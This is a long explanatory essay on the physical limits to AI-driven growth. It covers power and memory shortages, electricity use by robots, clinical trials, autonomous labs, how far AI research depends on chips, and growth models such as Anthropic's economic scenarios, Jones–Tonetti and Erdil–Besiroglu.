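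The high price of this electricity is unlikely to stop many projects. Electricity from less reliable turbines costs about $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, compared with as little as $60 from the grid in some states. For a one-gigawatt data centre running at 70 percent of capacity, an extra $140 per megawatt-hour adds about $860 million a year. But Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that such a data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the equipment lasts five years, the expensive power raises the total yearly cost by only about 10 percent, which is far less than the cost of leaving the equipment idle for a year.

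More seriously, a private plant may take as long to build as a grid connection takes to get. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of planned on-site gas projects in the United States, but satellite images suggest that only about a fifth of such projects had begun clearing land or building. Spencer and Singh expect 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site capacity worldwide by 2030, enough to supply 9 to 20 gigawatts of demand. In the United States, that would cover only 6 to 13 percent of the growth in data-centre capacity.

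All data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. In April 2026, the IEA projected that this would reach about 950 terawatt-hours by 2030. It kept the projection close to the previous year's despite booming investment, partly because of slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment.

This projection implies that AI computing will grow much more slowly than it does now. In the projection, reported by Enlit World, AI-focused data centres triple their electricity use to 465 terawatt-hours by 2030. If computing per watt keeps improving by about 40 percent a year, total AI computing can grow about 18-fold in five years, doubling every 14 months or so. Over the past year it grew 2.6-fold, by Epoch AI's estimate. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by more than a hundred, and AI-focused data centres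 would need about 3,000 terawatt-hours. Either growth in computing slows, chip efficiency improves much faster than before, or the IEA's projection is far too low.

### The scarcest input in 2026

Memory is probably the tightest limit worldwide at the end of 2026. Epoch AI found in May that all three major memory makers had effectively sold out. If power were scarcer than memory, unused chips would be piling up and memory makers would be cutting prices. In some places, such as Virginia, the grid may already be the tighter limit. Such local limits matter more widely because 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States.

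Power could well become the main limit within a few years. New memory factories take about two years to open, and many grid connections take more than twice as long. Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant, quoted in The Week, warns that AI companies could end up with "too many chips and not enough operable server farms".

So far, the shortages seem to limit the amount of AI work more than the capabilities of the best models. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing probably doesn't go to developing and running the most advanced models. The developers of those models can therefore increase their computing faster than the total supply grows, by outbidding other users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the 2.5-fold growth in new chip capacity.

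That can't go on indefinitely, because a company's share of the world's computing can't exceed 100 percent. Epoch AI concludes that continued scaling would eventually require the whole build-out to speed up. With capital spending on AI already approaching $1 trillion a year, this would mean dramatic changes to the economy. A shortage of computing could then slow progress in AI's abilities too, especially if AI research needs more computing.

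How much a chip shortage would hurt the economy depends on whether intelligence and physical output are complements. In the earlier worked example, halving intelligence output from 100 to 50 lowers total output by about 1 percent, from 1.98 to 1.96, when the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is 2, total output falls by almost half, from about 30 to 16. A chip shortage would therefore reduce output only slightly if the bottleneck argument is right and intelligence is already plentiful compared with physical capacity. Chips and power become much more important limits if the argument is wrong because people readily replace physical goods with digital ones.

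### More work from the same chips

The supply of AI work can also grow without new chips, because the cost of a given level of ability is falling fast. If it falls tenfold a year, the money that buys one answer today will buy a hundred equally good answers in two years.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen fast, but estimates of the rate vary widely. One earlier study it cites found that prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another found that the cost of solving problems from one mathematics test fell 24.5-fold a year, compared with 3.2-fold for a harder test. Price cuts may also reflect competition between companies, so a lower price doesn't always mean that the work uses less computing.

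The IEA reports that the energy used for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a data centre could do ten times as much of the same work next year with the same electricity. Kauf calculates that today's data centres could already produce more simple text than all the world's adults could read.

People have used these savings to take on more demanding work, and electricity use rose by 17 percent across all data centres in 2025 and by 50 percent in AI-focused ones. An AI agent carrying out a long task by itself can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer requires.

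Capacity for running AI agents has also grown unusually fast. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it had increased 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had increased 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on how fast chips can move data to and from memory and between one another, and newer chips do this faster as well as calculating faster.

Shortages are therefore likely to keep the newest and most demanding AI expensive, while work that AI can already do becomes cheap. For example, a firm that wants AI to plan kitchens needs a fixed level of ability, so a few years of falling costs could outweigh the effect of almost any plausible delay in building data centres.

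### Electricity for robots

The 59 million robots estimated earlier, enough for all physical work in the United States on generous assumptions, would each run 5,000 hours a year. If each draws an average of one kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater, they use

59 million × 1 kilowatt × 5,000 hours = 295 terawatt-hours a year.

The robots would use about 60 percent as much electricity as all data centres used in 2025, but only about 1 percent of the world's consumption, which was 28,600 terawatt-hours according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast that demand will grow by roughly 1,100 terawatt-hours a year, so the robots' use would equal about three months of that growth. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that solar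 power alone will add over 600 terawatt-hours a year, twice what the robots would need.

However, these robots would all be in the United States, which uses a little over 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so they would raise its demand by about 7 percent. If robot production doubled every year, half of this increase would come in the last year of the build-up. That would be a noticeable strain, but American utilities could see it coming several years ahead.

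The one-kilowatt figure is an assumption. At two kilowatts, the total would be 590 terawatt-hours, still about 2 percent of world consumption. The rest of the world has roughly 20 times as many workers as the United States, so using robots on the same scale there would take about 5,900 terawatt-hours at one kilowatt each. That is about a fifth of current world consumption, or more than five years of growth at the forecast rate.

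The computing that controls the robots could use more electricity than their motors. At Binder's rate of one server for every 130 workers, replacing the 74 million full-time workers in the earlier estimate would take about 570,000 servers. If each draws ten kilowatts day and night, they add about 50 terawatt-hours a year. But Binder's range of uncertainty includes needing a hundred times as much computing, which would use about 5,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than the United States uses today. These figures could shrink quickly if the energy needed per task keeps falling.

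Carrying enough electricity is a more immediate problem for robots than generating it. Spencer and Singh estimate that robots would need batteries that store about twice as much energy per kilogram to last an eight-hour shift on one charge, and that developing them would take around ten years at the present rate of improvement. Robots that work in one place can plug in. Others can swap batteries, but this raises costs and restricts their design.

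Electricity is thus a weak reason to doubt that robots could take over today's physical work, but it could be a much stronger limit on how fast physical output grows afterwards. Robots can replace workers in existing factories, but doubling the output of steel, cement and machines also takes far more power for the furnaces and mills. The world's electricity use would take almost 20 years to double at the 3.6 percent annual growth that the IEA forecasts to 2030. In Binder's scenarios, utilities double in two and a half to seven years.

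The IEA's forecast describes an economy that grows much as it does now, so it doesn't show that Binder's pace is impossible. Even in the higher of two cases that Spencer and Singh analyse, AI raises world output by only 3.8 percent by 2035. In the mid-2000s, China's electricity production grew fast enough to double in a little over five years. For the whole world to match that pace, manufacturers would have to expand their production of turbines, transformers or solar panels well before the robots needed the power. Gas turbine manufacturers already have years of orders to fill.

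## Experiments, trials and other waiting times in research

Better turbines, batteries and robot hands would ease several of the shortages described so far, but engineers must test them before factories can make them in large numbers. Scientists spend much of their time reading and calculating, but in most fields they also have to run physical experiments and wait for the results to find out whether their ideas are right. Cells have to multiply, reactions have to run, and a new aircraft has to go through thousands of hours of physical tests.

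### Twelve years to a new drug

Suppose a new drug takes four years of design and laboratory work, followed by eight years of trials in people. If AI made the first stage instant, the drug would still take eight years instead of twelve. These numbers are illustrative, but *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites an estimate that development can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion.

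As in the kitchen renovation, only a third of the time can shrink, so Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 1.5 times. Making design and laboratory work ten times faster would achieve most of that gain, cutting the total to 8.4 years, and further improvement could save at most another five months. Even these estimates are optimistic, because the first four years include experiments on cells and animals.

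AI could also raise the *yield*, the share of candidates that succeed. Suppose a company starts trials of ten drugs a year and one of them wins approval. If AI picked better candidates and two succeeded, the company would eventually get twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials. Each drug would still spend eight years in trials, however, so the higher yield would do little for people who are ill now.

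When attempts must be made one at a time, a higher success rate also saves time. A chemist who tries one recipe a month needs ten months on average to find one that works if a tenth of the recipes work, and five months if a fifth do.

How much a better yield is worth depends on which trials it improves. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives typical figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs:

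| Phase | Main purpose | People | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | First signs that it works | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Comparison with alternatives, wider safety | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the pass rates gives about 6 percent, so a company needs about 16 candidates for each one that passes all three phases. If every candidate passed phase 1, the company would need 11. But it would still have to run 11 phase 2 trials and three or four phase 3 trials, which are the long and expensive ones. Doubling the phase 3 pass rate would help much more, because it would halve the number of trials needed in every phase.

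So far, AI seems to have helped mainly in the early, cheaper stages of drug development. Bilodeau reports that the few drugs developed with AI that have reached trials have tended to do better than other drugs in phase 1, but that this advantage might not last in later phases.

Eight years also seems long for trials given the FDA's figures, in which even the slowest phases add up to less than seven years. The rest would have to come from gaps between phases and the FDA's review. If trials took four years instead of eight, instant design would make the whole process twice as fast.

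### Amodei's reply

The best-known case that AI could get past such delays is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, who runs Anthropic and trained as a biologist, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei accepts that even this AI would run into limits:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells, animals and hardware take their own time, and many experiments have to follow one another.
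- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Complexity.* Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- *People.* Laws, habits and governments are slow to change.
- *The laws of physics.* Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Amodei argues that these limits will constrain AI at first, but that AI will increasingly find ways around all of them except the laws of physics. For example, an AI might develop a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers can now learn only from live animals, or help build an instrument that collects the missing data.

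Amodei thinks perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy searching. Many could have come earlier. CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, is based on a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. Amodei therefore guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

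The CRISPR case is good evidence that the lack of an idea sometimes delays a discovery. It is weaker evidence about biology as a whole, because it was chosen in hindsight, as a success. In the 1980s, hundreds of other oddities in bacteria may have looked just as promising, and testing them all would have taken many experiments.

Amdahl's law also makes a tenfold gain hard to reach through faster thinking alone. If waiting for experiments takes up a fifth of the time between discoveries, faster thinking can make discoveries at most five times as frequent. The forecast therefore depends on running many experiments at once and on needing fewer of them. Amodei is open to the possibility of running many at once and expects some reduction in the number needed. But he is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments and hardware designs need several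 rounds.

Duraisamy gives Google DeepMind's AlphaFold as an example of a way around experiments. Mapping the structure of one protein used to take a whole PhD, and AlphaFold can now predict one in seconds. But it was trained on structures that Duraisamy estimates took about 100,000 PhD-years to produce. Fields without such an archive would have to build one first.

### Would better drugs need shorter trials?

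Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need a huge study to tell its effect from chance.

Trials of more effective drugs need fewer patients. Suppose half of patients recover without a drug and 60 percent recover with it. A trial needs about 390 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If 90 percent recovered with the drug, about 20 in each group would be enough. In general, doubling the size of the effect cuts the number of patients needed to roughly a quarter.

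Testing a drug's safety can require a large trial, however well the drug works. If a drug harms one person in a thousand, a trial that gives it to 20 people has a 2 percent chance of including anyone who is harmed. With 3,000 people, the chance is 95 percent.

The results for zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the drugmaker Takeda, suggest that trials can be large even when a drug's effect is large. In one study, 77 percent of patients on the drug had a clear or almost clear scalp after 16 weeks, compared with 7 percent on a placebo. A trial of a few dozen patients could have detected a difference that large, but the two main trials enrolled 693 and 1,108 people, according to Chovatiya (2026), in *Q&A*. The researchers were also comparing zasocitinib with an existing drug and presumably looking for less common side effects.

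Enrolling fewer patients in a trial would shorten recruitment, but each patient would still have to take the drug for as long as before. A drug for a skin disease shows results within weeks, while a drug against ageing might need decades. To shorten the wait, Amodei suggests using a biomarker, such as a blood test that shows early whether the drug is working. This could save years in every later trial, but researchers would first have to show that the blood test predicts a longer life.

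Amodei points out that COVID vaccines took nine months to be approved and arguably should have taken only about two. Trials can go much faster when a product works well and everyone treats it as urgent. The vaccines were a favourable case, though, because infections were so common that researchers soon knew whether vaccinated people were catching the virus less often.

The economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress. In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he argues that human failings, institutions and laws limit progress more than Amodei thinks. Like most of Dourado's obstacles, these limits are institutional, not physical.

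### AI drugs in trials

By mid-November 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is the closest to approval, with a decision due in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). In a phase 3 trial, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5 percent of patients within 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 percent of those taking deucravacitinib, a rival pill (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026).

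This is a very good result, but people dispute how much credit AI deserves. Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered".

In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the first patient a dose in what it calls the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug developed with generative AI. The drug, rentosertib, is for a disease that scars the lungs. If the trial takes the usual one to four years, the results will come between 2027 and 2030. Another closely watched drug candidate, which Verge Genomics used AI to identify as a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, failed to get beyond an early-stage trial.

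None of this tests Amodei's forecast, because the five to ten years start only once the very capable AI exists. Today's trial results are for drugs that researchers began developing years ago with much weaker AI, so a disappointing record so far is weak evidence about drugs that the models of late 2026 could design. Full trial results for those drugs will probably not arrive before the 2030s.

### Laboratories that run themselves

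In an *autonomous laboratory*, AI chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. The machines can work at night and handle many samples at once, which can matter more than how long each experiment takes.

Suppose a biologist wants to test 1,000 conditions for growing a cell. Each culture takes seven days to grow, and planning and handling add three days to each round. At ten cultures per round, the search takes 100 rounds, or 1,000 days. An autonomous laboratory that needs no time for planning and handling, and grows 100 cultures per round, finishes in 70 days. It is about 14 times faster even though the cells grow at the same speed. But if each culture depended on the result of the previous one, the laboratory could save only the three days of planning and handling per culture, making the search at most about 1.4 times faster.

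Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, thinks chemistry already has more ideas than it can test. He calls this the "execution gap" in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (Coley, 2026). Many molecules take months or years to make, and those that AI scores highest often perform worse than predicted. Coley helped build a robotic platform that made drug molecules from AI-designed recipes, but it worked only within narrow limits.

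Today's best autonomous laboratories can explore only the chemistry their equipment can handle. Sticky powders and thick liquids are difficult for robots, and AI-written recipes leave out details that a chemist would need. Coley writes that the molecules society needs most are unlikely to be within reach of these laboratories.

Even a successful reaction can be hard to interpret. After researchers reported in 2023 that an autonomous laboratory called A-Lab had made new inorganic materials, other chemists disputed the findings. If a laboratory produces results faster than anyone can interpret them, interpretation becomes the bottleneck, so Coley wants to judge such laboratories by how much they speed up learning rather than by how many experiments they run.

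Much laboratory work also depends on skill that is hard to put into words. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* describes a Harvard student who has operated on the brains of hundreds of mice. The surgical set-up has barely changed since the 1950s. Just fixing an anaesthetised mouse's head in a frame can take a beginner 30 minutes, and the landmarks on the skull differ from mouse to mouse.

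Scientists use an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of instrument, and manufacturers have automated only a few hundred. An automated centrifuge costs $80,000, while an ordinary one costs $2,000. The start-up Medra AI therefore wants to have general-purpose robot arms operate the cheap instruments that laboratories already own. Its founder, Michelle Lee, expects robots to reach full human dexterity in five to ten years, but the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg says the field is "not even close".

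Many useful experiments need less skill than mouse surgery, and machines have done some of them for decades. A machine first sold in 1957 let one technician run 60 blood tests an hour, and by the 1990s drug companies were screening hundreds of thousands of compounds a day. Drugs still take up to 15 years to develop. Faster screening didn't remove the later steps, and it couldn't show how the compounds would behave in a human body.

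Engineering prototypes also involve both quick and slow steps. An engineer at the defence company Anduril used to spend several days simulating the assembly of an actuator, a part that moves a machine. With software from the start-up Arda, it took 90 minutes, according to InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* ("Superintelligence runs into the physical world", 2026). A traditional automated production line still takes half a year to build and becomes useless when the part it makes changes shape. Arda hopes to cut the changeover to seven days with adaptable robot arms, so better software could shorten the physical step here too.

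### Why mathematics moved first

Mathematicians don't need cells, patients or prototypes to check a proof. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recounts how an OpenAI model took 88 hours in autumn 2026 to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed within weeks.

The next table compares how long a single test takes in different fields. The AI training figure is an outside estimate by the LessWrong user gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026), and the cell and animal figures come from Amodei.

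| Test | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Checking a short proof by computer | Milliseconds |
| Checking the 17-million-line Riemann proof | About a day |
| Experiment on cells | Days to weeks |
| One of the largest AI training runs | 3 to 4 months |
| Experiment on animals | Months or more |
| Phase 3 drug trial | 1 to 4 years |

Fast checking lets a model learn during training from a huge number of attempts that a computer has marked right or wrong. It also lets the model discard bad ideas within seconds when it works on a new problem. Mathematics is therefore easier for AI to learn than medicine, as well as quicker to check, so comparing the two fields can't isolate the effect of waiting times.

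Duraisamy guessed that AI could make pure mathematics about ten times faster. That now looks much too low for settling problems already stated, but it may be closer for mathematics as a whole. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. If people still have to do that work, it will limit how fast mathematics can advance, even though the limit isn't physical.

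### AI research and its chips

AI research has to wait on physical processes more than mathematics does, but less than medicine. Its experiments are computations, so researchers don't have to wait for anything to grow, but each experiment occupies physical chips. A new training method may work well in a small model and fail in a large one, so it may need a large test, which can occupy thousands of chips for months.

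Bob McGrew, who used to direct research at OpenAI and now runs Arda, thinks this limits how fast AI can improve itself. In an interview that InternetUA summarises, he criticises an argument popular in Silicon Valley since 2018. According to this argument, automating half of AI researchers' work would double the speed of progress, automating 90 percent would make it ten times faster, and automating 99 percent would make it a hundred times faster.

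Amdahl's law gives these numbers if researchers' work is the only thing that takes time. McGrew says that even in 2024, OpenAI's chips, their location and the network between them limited its research, not the number of people it had hired. McGrew estimates that AI companies now get about 35 percent of the discoveries their chips could produce. Full automation might raise this to 90 percent.

That would make research about 2.6 times as productive. McGrew compares it to the step from GPT-4o to o3, one of OpenAI's first models to reason at length before answering. Going from 90 to 99 percent would add only another tenth to productivity, so progress would then depend on getting more chips. The 35 percent is a rough judgement. McGrew's company also sells tools for physical industry, which is a commercial reason to stress physical limits.

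A weak point in the argument is that the number of experiments a chip can run isn't fixed. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. AI that improved training methods could therefore loosen the limit on its own research.

OpenAI's data suggest that training has recently improved very quickly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict unseen text after the first stage of training, before they learn to reason or follow instructions. Log-perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

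Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the measure fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's spending on computing grew steadily, so it can't easily explain such a sudden change. Better methods, or better use of the chips, probably account for much of it.

It doesn't follow that AI found those methods. According to gw, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training. When it solved the problem, it applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little, which fits this account. A backlog can produce a big jump only once, and the sevenfold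 figure looks large partly because earlier progress was slow.

Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own curve in response, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Broader indices of AI ability show no matching break in the trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggest that models may differ in how well they use longer answers, but this is only a hypothesis.

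METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains better evidence that AI is speeding up research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. By August 2026, Claude led more than 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion.

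The doubling also has a rival explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, observes that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when its AI was not yet good enough to do much research. That speed-up came with large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's may have come from the same change a year later.

A doubling is still compatible with McGrew's argument, which allows for a gain of about 2.6 times before chips become the limit. Small experiments may also miss some of the most valuable ideas. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantages appear only at large scale. An AI researcher with little computing power might test such an idea and wrongly reject it.

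Patel uses the transformer to argue the opposite. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that people could have invented it two years earlier, because the main ingredients already existed. If so, the missing step was the same as with CRISPR: somebody had to connect known ideas, which current AI does very well. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

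If McGrew is right, over the next few years the speed-up should level off at two to three times and then rise only as the supply of chips grows. If AI instead keeps finding ways to learn more from each experiment, research should continue to accelerate even if chip supply grows no faster than it does now.

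## What growth forecasts assume about the physical economy

Forecasts of economic growth with advanced AI range from slightly above the usual 2 percent a year to a doubling of the economy every year. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites several from people close to the AI industry. Dario Amodei has mentioned 10 to 15 percent a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner 30 percent or more, and Sholto Douglas "economic doublings", which Moll and Imas read as 100 percent a year. The two economists consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent is much more reasonable. They have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

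Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups disagree more about their starting assumptions than about AI. One of the most important starting assumptions in growth models is who or what will do the physical work.

### Growth rates and levels

Moll and Imas advise people to ask first how much richer a country will be in 15 years, and then to work out the growth rate.

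| Yearly growth | Size of the economy after 15 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's |
| 4.7% | 2 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times |
| 30% | 51 times |
| 100% | About 33,000 times |

They expect most people to settle on a much lower rate this way. The exercise shows how much a high growth rate implies, but it is weak evidence against high growth, because people's sense of how rich a country can become in 15 years comes from economies that needed workers to run their machines.

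Moll and Imas accept that standard theory allows explosive growth once machines can replace workers. But they think that double-digit growth would require five conditions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, and no physical input stays scarce.
3. Somebody can buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
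4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

Some models require less than this list. In the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, growth reaches 15 percent even though AI does under a third of all tasks, none of them physical, and hardly speeds up research. In one of the models that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu use, growth passes 30 percent with no technological progress at all. The second and third conditions are harder to do without, because even a fully automated factory needs materials and customers.

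### If AI changes only desk work

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Korinek, Jones and colleagues wrote for Anthropic (2026), models the US economy up to 2030. Output depends on many tasks that either workers or capital can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. About 62 percent of workers are in cognitive occupations such as management, sales and office work. In the model, AI has no direct effect on the other workers, such as electricians and construction workers.

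Each scenario sets how many tasks AI can do, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it saves each time and how often it works alone. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
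| Stock of capital, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The last row shows the effect of the physical bottleneck. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model, gives the example of construction. If AI speeds up designs and permits, more projects can start, so builders become scarcer and their wages rise.

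The extreme scenario also depends on an investment boom. Without AI, US GDP in 2030 would be about $33.5 trillion and the capital stock about 3.5 times as large, or $117 trillion. Adding 56 percent to that stock between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 would take about $66 trillion, or $19 trillion a year on top of ordinary investment. That annual amount is more than half of US GDP and about 20 times current capital spending on AI. The total stock would grow by about 15 percent a year, faster than South Korea's did at its peak.

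Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They justify this by pointing out that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and companies can build in a year or two. But this argument is unconvincing at $19 trillion a year, given the shortages of memory, turbines and grid connections.

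When capital is only a third as responsive in the model, the GDP gain falls from 32 to 21 percent. If the capital stock didn't respond to AI at all, the model's equations would give a gain of only about 4 percent, even if every displaced worker found a new job at once. Automation moves work from people to capital, so without more capital the existing stock has to cover more tasks. The extreme scenario is therefore poor evidence that better software could produce double-digit growth without a building boom.

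The same equations also show how far AI could raise output if it did all cognitive work at no cost and everybody moved into the other occupations. With today's capital stock, output would roughly double. If capital responded as it does in the main scenarios, output would rise nearly sixfold, with about 4.5 times as much capital. Reaching that level would take growth of about 12 percent a year for 15 years, or 6 percent a year for 30 years, on top of ordinary growth. So even if robots never improve, the model allows double-digit growth for a time if investment is fast enough.

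Korinek and colleagues end their forecast at 2030 largely because it leaves out rapid advances in robotics. It also omits some of the ways AI could speed up research. In their model, the share of GDP that goes to research is the same with or without AI, so when AI raises GDP by 32 percent, research also rises by 32 percent. New ideas accumulate slowly, so by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. They think this is probably an underestimate, and Anthropic reports that more than one reviewer agreed.

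The scenarios are also too optimistic because, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out, the model calculates what the economy could produce but not whether anyone could afford to buy it. In the extreme scenario, 12 percent of workers are unemployed, and total labour income is almost the same as it would be without AI. Firms might not invest trillions of dollars to serve customers whose incomes had barely risen.

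### If machines take over tasks gradually

Another way to forecast growth is to study past automation. Jones and Tonetti built a model of the US economy in which people and machines both improve at each task, but machines improve faster. Once a machine becomes cheaper than a worker for some task, firms switch. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving.

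By one estimate, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950. If firms had automated no tasks after that year, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its growth in *total factor productivity*, the part of output growth that extra workers and capital don't explain. Better machines alone would have helped little, because the tasks left to people would have held back growth.

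In this model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, which makes bottlenecks severe. Jones and Tonetti calculate that doing half of all paid labour infinitely well, as AI might do with cognitive tasks, would raise GDP by less than a fifth. The calculation holds everything else fixed, so displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks and nobody builds more machines.

In the full model, firms automate more tasks over time, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Jones and Tonetti run the model under two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In this second scenario, income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

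These numbers are preliminary. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post Bayesian Investor wrote a few months later, gives 13 percent by 2040 for the fastest case. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, because automation could come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

Jones and Tonetti treat robots as capital, along with all other machines from combine harvesters to chatbots, and in each run one parameter sets how fast all machines improve. The fast run therefore assumes that robots that wire buildings will improve as quickly as computers did. The 3 percent yearly fall in robot prices is closer to the slow run, although better AI could cut the cost of robot work much faster. Both runs fix investment at a fifth of output, so neither includes the kind of investment boom that Anthropic's extreme scenario depends on.

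Their historical estimates are also fragile. They used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated and when, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The model is most useful for showing how much the last few tasks matter, and when. If people must always do 5 percent of tasks, perfect automation of the other 95 percent raises output about 3.6-fold. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. But in the model's slow run, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether or not machines can eventually do those last tasks.

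### If machines can replace every worker

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews arguments that economic growth could exceed 30 percent a year if AI can replace human workers across most or all tasks. Investment could then add labour as well as machines.

Their simplest model has no technological progress. Output depends on capital and on workers, who can be human or artificial, and society invests a share *s* of output in more of both. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an artificial worker costs no more than

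$150,000 × s^(10/7).

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing power to match a human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, investing a fifth of output, a normal share for Western countries, is enough to support the forecast growth. They find that construction delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly.

But the $15,000 does not include a robot body. The hypothetical robot from the discussion of costs, which sells for $100,000 and works at half of human speed, does the work of 1.25 full-time employees, so replacing one worker requires $80,000 worth of robots. If 46 percent of work needs such a body, the average artificial worker costs about $52,000, and society has to invest almost half of its output. The true share would be higher, because the formula assumes that little capital wears out each year, while this robot lasts only three years. With Damon Binder's hypothetical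 $30,000 robot, which does the work of four people, the required share is only 23 percent. Much of the disagreement about explosive growth is therefore about how much work a robot can do for its price.

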